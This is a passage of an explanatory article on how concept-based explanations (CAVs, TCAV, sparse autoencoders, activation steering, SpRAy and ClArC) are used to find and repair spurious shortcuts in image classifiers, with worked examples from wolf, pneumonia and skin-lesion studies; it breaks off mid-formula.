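# Testing and debugging neural networks by changing the concepts that explanations identify

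## Concepts, explanations and faults in neural networks

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Nobody writes down the rule the program uses to classify photographs or X-rays, so researchers have built explanation methods that try to recover part of it. Some of these methods give their results in terms of concepts, which are properties that a person can name or recognise in inputs, such as stripes, a snowy background or a polite tone. If such an explanation indicates that a network for diagnosing skin cancer responds to the sticking plaster beside a mole, an engineer can try to remove that response. The outcome provides evidence about both the network and the explanation.

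### Inside an image classifier

A network that sorts photographs into wolves and huskies, for example, receives each photograph as a long list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the products in many combinations and passes each sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The results become the input of the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces a score for "wolf" and a score for "husky". The network assigns the photograph the label with the higher score.

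Activations are the numbers that the network computes at an inner layer for a given input. They differ from photograph to photograph, while the weights change only with further training. A layer with 512 activations places every photograph at a point in a 512-dimensional space, and researchers look for concepts in this space. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys methods that look at single neurons and methods that look at whole layers. In the whole-layer approach, a concept is a direction. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) defines it loosely as a vector that represents the activations of the inputs that have the concept.

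A gradient is a rate of change. If raising one activation by 0.01 raises the wolf score by 0.03, the gradient of the wolf score with respect to that activation is 3. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights. It computes how the error on labelled photographs would change with each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. Many explanation methods instead hold the weights fixed and take gradients with respect to pixels or activations.

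Fine-tuning is the routine practice of further training an already trained network, which changes its weights. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual method for medical images, which is to start with a network trained on a large collection of everyday photographs and fine-tune it on X-rays. Engineers may fine-tune all the layers or only the last few, and that choice can determine whether a repair works.

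### High scores for bad reasons

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, describes a well-known faulty classifier for telling wolves from huskies. The researchers trained it on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. They built in this fault on purpose, to see whether people would notice it, and trained only the final step, a simple linear classifier that took its inputs from an early layer of Google's Inception network. The example therefore illustrates the problem well, but it is not evidence of how often the problem occurs.

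Zech and colleagues found a fault in pneumonia detection that nobody had planted. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The label "pneumonia" was on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on X-rays from both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Its AUC fell to 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which were not used in training. Even a rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the two-hospital test.

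The published version of the study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, adds an experiment that comes closer to showing cause and effect. It used training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of the X-rays from each hospital showed pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the shares were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. As the hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the network did better on X-rays from the training hospitals and worse on those from elsewhere.

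This study is also the source of an often-repeated story about a hospital tag, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. The heat maps that highlighted the token came from a separate network trained to identify the hospital. That network did not need the token, because on average 35.7 of 49 image regions were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. Painting over the token would therefore have left the hospital identifiable from most of the image. Anyone trying to remove "the hospital tag" from a pneumonia network should likewise expect the rest of the image to reveal the hospital.

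Snow and hospital are spurious features because they predict the label in the training data but have no proper connection with the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which appears only when a network relies on that correlation. The correlation can come from the world (land birds live on land) or from the way somebody collected the sample. A spurious feature can still predict the label at other hospitals. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung and which therefore often appear in X-rays labelled with that condition. A network that detects tubes could pass tests at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients in an emergency department.

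### Averages that hide a failing group

Ordinary accuracy is a poor way to find such faults because the photographs that would expose them are rare. Here are invented results for the wolf classifier on 1,000 test photographs.

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Wolf without snow | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Husky without snow | 450 | 441 | 98% |
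| Husky on snow | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 917 | 91.7% |

A classifier with 91.7% overall accuracy is only 30% accurate on wolves without snow, which is worse than random guessing. That 30% is its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the network does worst. Each group combines one label with one value of the suspected spurious feature. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines groups the same way.

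Real gaps are about as large. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds so that water birds mostly appeared over water; only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a water bird on land. Standard training gave 97.3% average accuracy on the test images but 60.0% in the worst group. On a set of celebrity faces, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and the spurious feature was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Accuracy on the training images did not reveal the problem, since it was at least 99.9% even in the worst group because the networks had memorised the exceptions. The problem persists with newer practice. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same pattern of perfect training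 scores and poor minority-group scores, with the steepest drops where the spurious feature was simple, such as background brightness.

Worst-group accuracy is limited because someone must already suspect snow in order to sort the photographs by it. The training data also can't establish which features are spurious. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) restates a result from earlier work that two different causal structures can produce exactly the same training data but differ in which feature will stay reliable. An explanation can at best identify snow as a candidate, and a person has to know that snow does not make an animal a wolf.

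### Where and what

The older and more common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which scores each part of an input, such as each pixel, by its influence on the output. For images, the scores form a heat map. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether heat maps reveal a spurious background that is known to be present. They trained a network on birds that all appeared against sky and dogs that all appeared against bamboo forest. The network still distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy when the images contained no animal, so it had learned the backgrounds. Fifteen attribution methods all gave weight to the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, their maps had similarities of 0.78 to 0.98 with a reference map derived from the attribution of the background alone. Against a stricter reference that gave the animal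 no weight, the similarities ranged from 0.06 to 0.70, so the maps did not mark the background exclusively.

You can identify a background from its place in the image, but location often doesn't tell you which feature a network is using. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows a heat map for a woodpecker, the Northern Flicker, that highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The map doesn't show whether the colour or the shape mattered. In another example, a network estimates people's ages, and the heat maps for three faces mark the same region around the eyes. The network responds to different features there: large irises and round eyes for a small child, more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows for a young adult, and heavy wrinkles for a person over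 sixty.

Feature attribution shows where in the input the influence lies, and a concept explanation is supposed to show what the network responds to. To find these concepts, Achtibat and colleagues split the heat map among the units of an inner layer and collect, for each unit, the image patches for which it matters most. For the woodpecker, the largest contribution came from a dotted texture, which nothing in the plain heat map singled out. The researchers chose the names "dots" and "red spot" from their reading of the patches, which they call subjective. Other methods start with a concept that a person has chosen and illustrated with examples, then look for a matching direction in the activations. Concept activation vectors (CAVs) are the main example.

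Lee and colleagues point out a weakness in concept explanations that use classifiers trained on activations. Such a classifier may detect information about snow in a layer even though nothing later in the network uses it. Because this shows only a correlation, testing whether the wolf score depends on the snow information requires changing that information.

### Explain, suspect, change, measure

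Testing and debugging with concepts follows a cycle of four steps. An explanation method produces candidate concepts, and a person forms a hypothesis about one of them. Someone then changes that concept in the inputs, in the activations, or in the weights through fine-tuning, and measures the network again. In *Reveal to Revise* (2023), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues largely automated this cycle for medical images, and *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends their work with better ways of finding and modelling the affected images.

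A fault that Pahde and colleagues found in networks that estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays illustrates the early steps of debugging. A concept visualisation showed the letter "L", a lead marker that radiologists use to indicate which side of the body is in the image. The hypothesis is that the marker's relative size gives away the child's age, because the dataset scales all hands to the same size and the marker therefore looks bigger next to a younger child's hand. A search for unusual clusters among the heat maps had missed this fault. To measure the effect of a correction, the team inserted the suspect object into test images and recorded the network's accuracy on them and the share of the heat map that still fell on the object.

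People go through this cycle either to test the explanation or to repair the network. The test is whether removing snow changes the network's output in the predicted way, as it should if the network uses snow. A repair should make the network more accurate where it used to fail. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. If deleting snow from the activations makes the wolf scores collapse, the explanation has passed its test, but the classifier is now useless because it had learnt little else about wolves.

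Pahde and colleagues added the words "Clever Hans" (the name of a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language) to some training images of a single class of skin lesion. A VGG-16 network then scored 86.9% on the original test images and 19.1% when every test image carried the words. Although the fault was known, four different corrections left accuracy on the altered images between 18.9% and 32.4%. The team had fine-tuned only the last layers and concluded that this was not enough for the network to learn another way of doing the task. The correction that worked best on VGG-16, a penalty on the network's sensitivity to the region containing the words, raised a ResNet-18 network's accuracy on the altered images from 35.6% to 75.7%.

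Even a repair that removes its target can do damage elsewhere. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others. Alavi shows in a simplified linear model that accuracy can fall for some groups of images even if reliance on the other shortcuts does not increase. In this model, each feature adds evidence for the right label if present and the same amount against it if absent, and the answer is correct if the total is positive. Suppose the animal counts for 2, snow for 1.5, and a photo agency's watermark, common on wolf pictures, for 3. A wolf on snow without the watermark scores 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, which is correct. If the network stops using snow, the score falls to 2 − 3 = −1, an error, because the evidence from snow no longer offsets the missing watermark. The hardest case, a wolf with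 neither snow nor watermark, improves from −2.5 to −1 but is still wrong. In Alavi's experiments, deep networks showed gains and losses of the predicted kind.

Conversely, behaviour can improve while the explanation hardly changes. In one of their corrections, Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned a third design, EfficientNet-B0, while adding the planted words' concept direction to the activations of every image. Accuracy on the altered images rose from 30.2% to 79.4%, but the share of the heat map on the words went from 63.9% to 65.6%. They suggest that this correction encourages the network to find another strategy without directly penalising the old one. Someone who checked the repair only with heat maps would have missed the improvement.

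A repair can improve a network's accuracy without showing that the rationale for the repair was right. A clear example comes from visual question answering, where a network answers written questions about pictures. Such networks often guess from the question alone, so some methods fine-tune them to be sensitive to the image regions that people consider relevant. One such method, HINT, raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% on a test set whose usual answers differ from those in training. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the fine-tuning with the relevance scores inverted, so that the network became sensitive to the wrong regions, and got 48.0%. With random regions they got 48.1%. They then replaced the regions with a penalty that pushed the score of every answer towards zero, applied it to 1% of the training data, and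 got 48.9%. All these versions also lowered accuracy on the training set, and the researchers conclude that the gain came from weakening the habit of guessing. Without the runs on wrong and random regions, HINT's gain would have looked like evidence that the network had started to use the right parts of the picture.

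## How a concept is located and scored inside a network

Before researchers can test whether a network uses stripes, they have to find out how its activations represent them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors (CAVs) for this purpose. Computing a CAV doesn't change the network, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the network's labels.

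### From example pictures to a direction

The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect one set of pictures that show the concept and one set that don't. The second set usually consists of random photographs. For the first, Kim and colleagues used labelled collections and, in one case, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. An analyst could also have an image model generate them.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer. In an image network, a layer typically holds many numbers for each position on a grid, and the procedure strings them all together into one long list per picture.
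3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of lists apart. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and predicts "stripes" if the total exceeds a threshold.
4. Keep the weights. The points where the total exactly equals the threshold form a flat boundary between the two sets. The list of weights, read as a vector, is the normal to that boundary, which means that it stands at right angles to it, and it points towards the striped side. Rescaled to length 1, this vector is the CAV.

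The classifier's accuracy on new pictures indicates whether the layer carries information about the concept. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to detect at every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose towards the output. Accuracy on the training pictures is uninformative. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 concepts, each on 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without. Every classifier separated its training pictures perfectly, because a layer has far more activations than there were pictures. On new pictures, the classifiers averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

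### Counting the signs

Testing with CAVs (TCAV) uses the direction to examine a class, such as "zebra". Write f(x) for the activations of an input x at the chosen layer, h for the function by which the later layers turn those activations into the zebra score, and v for the CAV. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes, for that input, is

S(x) = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

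Here ∇h is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The TCAV score is a proportion:

TCAV score = (number of zebra inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra inputs)

A score near 1 means that a tiny step towards stripes nearly always raises the zebra score, and 0.5 is usually read to mean that stripes have no consistent effect. The table gives an invented example with five zebra photographs and a layer that has only two activations. The third column uses a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), so its first entry is 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2.0.

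| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity, CAV (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity, CAV (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.45) | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| 3 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 4 | (−1.0, 0.8) | 0.04 | −0.32 |
| 5 | (−3.0, −1.5) | −3.00 | −3.30 |
| TCAV score | | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The TCAV score counts the sign of each sensitivity and ignores its size, so it can suggest that a concept favours a class even when the average effect is negative. With the first CAV, four of the five sensitivities are positive, which gives a score of 0.8 for stripes and "zebra". Three of those four are close to zero, however, and the negative one outweighs all the positive ones combined. The average sensitivity is −0.18, so a step along the CAV would on average lower the zebra score. Kim and colleagues pointed out that the score ignores size and noted that one could use a measure that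 takes it into account.

Counting signs also makes the score fragile. The last column uses a CAV 16 degrees away from the first, a difference that a new draw of random photographs might produce. The two large sensitivities hardly change, but the three small ones turn negative, and the score drops from 0.8 to 0.2. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. But if some inputs have a sensitivity of zero, the score can keep varying however large N becomes. An analyst may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Averaging over several runs helps, and Kim and colleagues recommended it from the start.

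Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, suggest replacing each yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α sets its steepness. A sensitivity near zero then counts as about half a vote. With α = 1, the two columns of the table give 0.51 and 0.46 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. This reduces the fragility more than it corrects the neglect of size, because no effect can count for more than one vote and sensitivities of −3 and −30 still count almost the same.

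### Testing against random concepts

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, with a fresh set of random photographs each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. This test removed a CAV for "dotted" that had a high score for zebras at one layer of the GoogLeNet image classifier. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) instead train classifiers to separate one random set from another, compute TCAV scores for the resulting meaningless directions, and accept a concept only if its average score differs from theirs at p < 0.01.

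The test does not guard against badly chosen concept pictures, because only the random photographs change from run to run. If every picture of stripes also shows grass, all 500 CAVs can point partly towards grass, and their scores can still agree closely.

The choice of layer also affects the score. If the network applies only linear operations after that layer, the gradient is the same for every input, so a single CAV gets a score of exactly 0 or 1 even when its effect is tiny. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out.

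### A direction that separates well can point the wrong way

A linear classifier finds the combination of activations that best separates the two sets, which may not be the direction in which activations move when the concept appears. Suppose a layer of a skin-cancer network has two activations, and a sticking plaster raises the first by 1 and does not change the second. Brightness, which is unrelated to plasters, raises both equally. Three photographs without a plaster give (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4). The same three with a plaster give (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4).

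The first activation alone can't separate these groups, because its values are 0, 2 and 4 in one and 1, 3 and 5 in the other. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the brightness and leaves 0 for photographs without the plaster and 1 for those with it. The classifier therefore learns the direction (1, −1), but adding the plaster moves every photograph's activations along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away. Brightness is a distractor here, a signal that is unrelated to the concept but still affects the classifier's weights.

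The error carries over to the TCAV score. Imagine that the melanoma score depends only on the second activation and falls by 1 whenever that activation rises by 1, so that its gradient is (0, −1) everywhere. Adding a plaster has no effect at all on this network. Yet the sensitivity along (1, −1), rescaled to length 1, is +0.71 for every photograph, and the TCAV score is a perfect 1. Along (1, 0) the sensitivity is 0, which is correct. (Taken literally, the formula then gives a score of 0, because zero is not greater than zero. Schnoor and colleagues list this among its defects.)

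Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) work through the general case of this example in *Navigating Neural Space*. If the distractor runs at 45 degrees with variance 1 and the remaining noise has variance σ² in each activation, the best separating direction is (1, −0.5/(σ² + 0.5)). With σ² = 0.1, this direction is 40 degrees away from the concept's true direction. More random noise makes the error smaller, because the classifier then gains less by cancelling the distractor.

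Their remedy is to turn the calculation round. An ordinary CAV comes from predicting the concept label from the activations. Pahde and colleagues instead predict each activation from the label, which gives the direction

h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

where a stands for the activations and t for the label. With a yes-or-no label, this is simply the average activations with the concept minus the average without it. In the plaster example, (3, 2) − (2, 2) = (1, 0), as it should be. They call the result a pattern-based CAV, although it involves no classifier. It also behaves sensibly when the activations differ in scale. If one activation becomes ten times larger, its entry in the pattern grows tenfold, while its weight in an unpenalised logistic classifier shrinks to a tenth.

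To check this on real networks, the team made pictures for which they knew the true direction. They added timestamps to some melanoma photographs, brightened some hand X-rays, and used synthetic birds whose parts they could swap. For each picture, they took the difference between its activations with and without the concept. At all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network, the pattern-based directions were closer to these differences than the ordinary CAVs were, but the ordinary CAVs better separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

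The team also knew what the TCAV scores should be for the synthetic birds. One part, such as the beak or the wings, defined each class and the other parts varied at random, so the network had to use that part. The pattern-based directions gave the most extreme scores possible on all three network designs. The classifier-based directions did so only on ResNet-18 and understated the dependence on the defining part in the other two designs. The choice of direction also affects repairs. In one comparison, the team fine-tuned VGG-16 with a penalty on its sensitivity to the timestamp direction. The share of the heat map on the timestamp fell from 62% to 55% with a standard CAV and to 26% with a pattern-based one.

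Ordinary CAVs are still better for detecting whether a concept is present, as Pahde and colleagues say. The difference of averages also has a weakness, because their proof that noise does not matter assumes that the noise is independent of the concept. If photographs with plasters were also brighter, by 2 units on average, the difference in the example would be (3, 2), most of which is brightness.

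Such correlations seem to be common in practice. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues took pictures without horses that a classifier had mislabelled as horses, and used them as the "horse" examples to train a second classifier. They repeated this for all 148 concepts. The second classifiers were trained without any examples of the concept, but they detected it in new pictures with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the first ones. The average cosine similarity between the two CAVs was 0.62, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The CAVs for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the 0.62 arises because the second classifier was trained on the first one's mistakes, so the figure is a poor measure of how much of a typical CAV is spurious. But the 74% accuracy does show that a respectable accuracy can't establish what a CAV represents.

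### Layers, entangled concepts and position

Even a well-estimated CAV is specific to one layer, one collection of pictures and sometimes one part of the picture. Nicolson and colleagues examined all three restrictions using photographs and Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes in which they could control which concepts occur together.

The researchers first found that, in most networks, a concept activation vector (CAV) at one layer can't have the same effect as a CAV for the same concept at a later layer. Many layers replace negative values with zero, so adding 1 to an activation of −2 changes nothing downstream, while adding 1 to an activation of 3 raises the result by 1. No fixed vector at the later layer can match both effects. In their experiments, CAVs for "striped" at neighbouring layers matched each other better than random directions did, but some mismatch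 remained even after the researchers optimised the second vector to remove it.

TCAV scores from different layers can contradict each other. In a network trained on Elements, classifiers detected shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer tested, but the TCAV score for "cross" indicated a positive influence on one class at one layer and a negative influence at the next. In a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, scores at a late layer indicated that stripes favour "tiger" and "leopard", but scores at earlier layers indicated no sensitivity to stripes. An agreement score for each pair of concept and class measures how common such contradictions are. It is 1 if all layers give the same direction of influence and 0 if they split evenly. The averages were 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the photographs, but 23% and 14% of the pairs, respectively, scored 0.5 or less, which with eight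 layers means that at least two gave a different result from the rest. An analyst who tests only one layer cannot tell whether a given pair is among these.

Entanglement means that a CAV labelled with one concept also encodes another. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, colours and shapes combined freely. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" grew more similar with each version, and in the third they were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. The CAVs for mutually exclusive colours pointed in partly opposite directions, so the CAV for "red" also encoded "not blue" and "not green".

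In the second version, "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which is defined without reference to colour. The researchers consider the score misleading because the network recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, and so probably did not rely on red. But every red object in this dataset is a triangle, so a network that used red as extra evidence for a triangle could have recognised them all too. Only an image that breaks this pattern, such as a red striped square, could show whether the CAV or the network had mixed up "red" and "triangle".

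The third finding is that a CAV can depend on position. The activations preserve where things are in the picture, so a CAV trained on examples with stripes on the left can represent "stripes on the left". To show this, Nicolson and colleagues arranged the CAV's entries back into the layer's grid and calculated the length of the vector at each position. For a CAV trained on stripes on the left, the lengths in the right half of the grid were close to zero. They then trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". The CAV for stripes on the left had a high score for this class, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ from chance. Here the dependence on position is useful because it shows that the network treats the same texture differently in different places.

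A melanoma classifier shows how these problems combine. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular blood vessels. The classifiers that define the CAVs were only 50% to 65% accurate when the second set was random skin photographs, and 60% to 75% accurate when it was photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. With the labelled photographs, however, the CAV for regular vessels was most similar to the CAV for irregular vessels, its opposite, probably because both used the same second set. The TCAV scores still looked convincing because they agreed across layers and the irregular features counted towards cancer, as a doctor would expect. The researchers concluded that nobody should interpret these scores. They also tested rulers, which are a possible spurious feature in such photographs. The ruler CAVs were accurate, but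 the score was positive at one layer and negative at another.

### Concepts without labelled examples

With CAVs, an analyst can only test concepts that someone has already thought of. Other methods find directions first, and people name them afterwards. One approach, which Nicolson and colleagues attribute to Ghorbani and others, cuts the pictures of a class into small segments and groups similar segments into clusters. The analyst then uses a cluster, such as one of black-and-white patches, as the example set for a concept and trains a CAV on it as before.

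Matrix factorisation finds concept directions without a classifier. It stacks the activations of many pictures, or pieces of pictures, into a table A and finds two smaller tables whose product approximates it, A ≈ UV. Each row of V is a concept direction, and each row of U lists how much of each direction one picture or piece contains. The analyst chooses the number of directions in advance, often a few dozen at most.

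A sparse autoencoder (SAE) extends this idea to thousands of directions or more. It is a second, smaller network that receives the activations a of the first and computes a long list of feature values

z = ReLU(Ea + b)

where E and b are learned numbers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. From z it then tries to rebuild the original activations as Dz + c. Training makes two things small at once: the error of the rebuilt activations and, in the classic version, the sum of the feature values. The second requirement pushes most features to zero on any given input, so that each picture or sentence uses only a few out of the large set. Each column of D is a concept direction, and the matching entry of z is the strength of that concept in the input.

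None of these methods names the features it finds. A person, or now often a language model, looks at the inputs on which a feature is strongest and writes a label such as "stripes", which may be too broad or wrong. The labels for ordinary CAVs carry a similar risk, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers check them less. Researchers have to work out what a direction found without labels means, but they tend to assume that a CAV trained on pictures of horses means "horse".

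### Readable concepts and used concepts

According to Schnoor and colleagues, the accuracy of a CAV's classifier helps to show whether the network encodes the concept, and the sensitivity computed with the same CAV helps to show whether the network uses it for its prediction. As Lee and colleagues warned, a network can encode a concept without using it. SAEs and matrix factorisation show only what the network encodes, because they are fitted to reproduce the activations, regardless of what the later layers do with them.

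Kim and colleagues tested whether TCAV can reveal which concepts a network uses. They built a dataset of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each, and trained four networks on versions with different probabilities of a wrong caption. A network could learn the task from the picture, the caption or both, so the researchers measured its accuracy on pictures without captions to see which it had learned. All four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, even the one whose training captions were always right. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores showed the same pattern in both classes. This agreement is good evidence for TCAV because the accuracy test does not depend on CAVs, although the experiment covers only one artificial dataset with two very different concepts.

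The researchers also tried TCAV on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For the mild grade, the TCAV score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up, and the network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight for the mild grade. The score is consistent with the errors but doesn't establish that the aneurysms caused them.

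A sensitivity measures the effect of a tiny step from an input's current activations, which can differ from the effect of having the concept at all. Suppose the zebra score rises with the level of stripes up to 1 and then stays flat, and ordinary zebra photographs have a level of 3. A tiny step along the stripes direction doesn't change the zebra score, so every sensitivity is 0 and so is the TCAV score. The network may still depend completely on stripes, but you would see this only by lowering the level from 3 to below 1, which would make the zebra score fall.

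## Changing a concept in the activations without retraining

A sensitivity of zero can mean that a network does not use stripes, or that the photograph already has so many that a small change makes no difference. To tell which, you have to change the level of stripes substantially. You can do this by running the photograph through the network up to the chosen layer, adding a positive or negative multiple of the concept direction to its activations, and letting the later layers compute the output as usual. This is called steering, especially in work on language models.

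Steering is a causal test. It changes the activations along one direction and keeps the weights and the rest of the activations the same, so that change must have caused any change in the output. The test doesn't establish whether the direction represents a concept such as stripes.

### Replacing the tiny step with a real one

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, built such a step into a score that they call Robust CAV. For one picture, it is

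s = p(a + αv) − p(a)

where a stands for the picture's activations at the layer, v for the CAV rescaled to length 1, α for the length of the step, and p for the probability that the later layers assign to the class. The score for a whole class is the share of its pictures for which s is not negative, minus 0.5, so that 0 means no consistent effect. To find out whether a score could have arisen by chance, the researchers shuffle the labels "concept" and "no concept" among the example pictures, train a new classifier and score its meaningless direction. They repeat this up to 500 times and count how often the meaningless score is at least as far from zero as the real one.

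Checking the method requires pictures for which the correct answer is known, so Pfau and colleagues made two datasets in which they could show a network the same picture with more or less of a concept and record how much its output changed. The first contains small pictures of clothes. In the training pictures, every T-shirt had a spiral texture and other shirts had a zigzag one. For the test, the researchers blended a little zigzag into the T-shirts. The second contains microscope images of lymph nodes. The training images of cancerous tissue had raised contrast, and for the test the researchers changed the contrast by 3%, which is barely visible. A good score should rank the pictures in the same order as the recorded changes.

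On the lymph node images, Robust CAV ordered 92% of image pairs correctly, while TCAV's sensitivities ordered 45% correctly, no better than guessing. On the clothing images, the figures were 64% and 53%. The 45% comes from the earliest of four layers; at the other three, TCAV reached 68% to 70%, against 83% to 91% for Robust CAV. Step length explains only part of the gap, since at the earliest layer a step of 0.1 still ordered 81% of the pairs correctly, compared with 94% for a step of 10 and 91% for a step of 100. Part of the rest may come from the version of TCAV in the comparison, which used the cosine similarity between gradient and CAV and therefore ignored the size of the gradient.

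The team also checked for false alarms on GoogLeNet, using pairs of concept and class that seem unrelated, such as textures and "great white shark". TCAV with its usual t-test found a significant effect every time. Robust CAV found a significant effect in 13% of cases, and in none after correcting for the number of tests. Most of this improvement comes from the shuffled labels, because Robust CAV with the t-test still gave false alarms in 93% of cases. Some of these effects may be real, though, since nobody knows for certain that GoogLeNet does not use texture to recognise sharks.

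### Finding an artifact by clustering heat maps

Robust CAV still needs someone to suggest a concept, such as contrast or zigzags. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which begins by searching for possible artifacts, or spurious features in the training pictures, and ends with an edited network.

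The search uses Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), an existing method that the team extended to large datasets. It has four steps.

1. Compute a heat map for every picture of a class.
2. Link each heat map to the few others that resemble it most.
3. Use these links to place the pictures in a space with few dimensions, where pictures with similar heat maps lie close together.
4. Split the pictures into clusters and look at the ones that stand apart.

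In the ImageNet class "garbage truck", the heat maps in one cluster marked the bottom left corner of the photographs, where there was a watermark. In the class "stole", a cluster of heat maps marked the heads of shop mannequins. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so Anders and colleagues ranked them by a score for how clearly their clusters separate, then inspected 103 by hand. A higher score was a good indicator of a suspicious feature among the 20 highest-ranked classes but was uninformative among the 20 lowest, a few of which also contained suspicious features.

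A person still has to judge the clusters. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters showed good examples of swimming trunks, and only the third, men's bare upper bodies, was a plausible artifact. SpRAy can also miss a fault. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, and for each network coloured 20% of the examples of one digit. The network trained with coloured eights often misread other digits in that colour, but its heat maps did not form separate clusters. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* also reports that SpRAy struggles when features are complex or when very few pictures lack the usual combination of label and artifact. This matters in practice because ClArC needs to know which pictures contain the artifact.

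Searching the activations for outliers does not reliably find altered training photographs. Anders and colleagues tested this by adding a small grey patch to some photographs. The search separated the altered photographs perfectly (an AUC of 1.0) when they also had false labels, as in a deliberate attack. When the patch was on correctly labelled aeroplanes, the search did about as well as chance (an AUC of about 0.5). The later layers still represent a patched aeroplane as an aeroplane, so its activations are not unusual.

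### Taking the artifact out or putting it everywhere

The examples with the artifact come from the suspicious cluster, and those without it come from the rest of the class. A linear classifier trained to separate their activations gives a CAV, v, for the artifact. ClArC can use v in two ways.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) adds a fixed calculation after the chosen layer and leaves all the weights alone:

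a′ = a − (v · a − m)v

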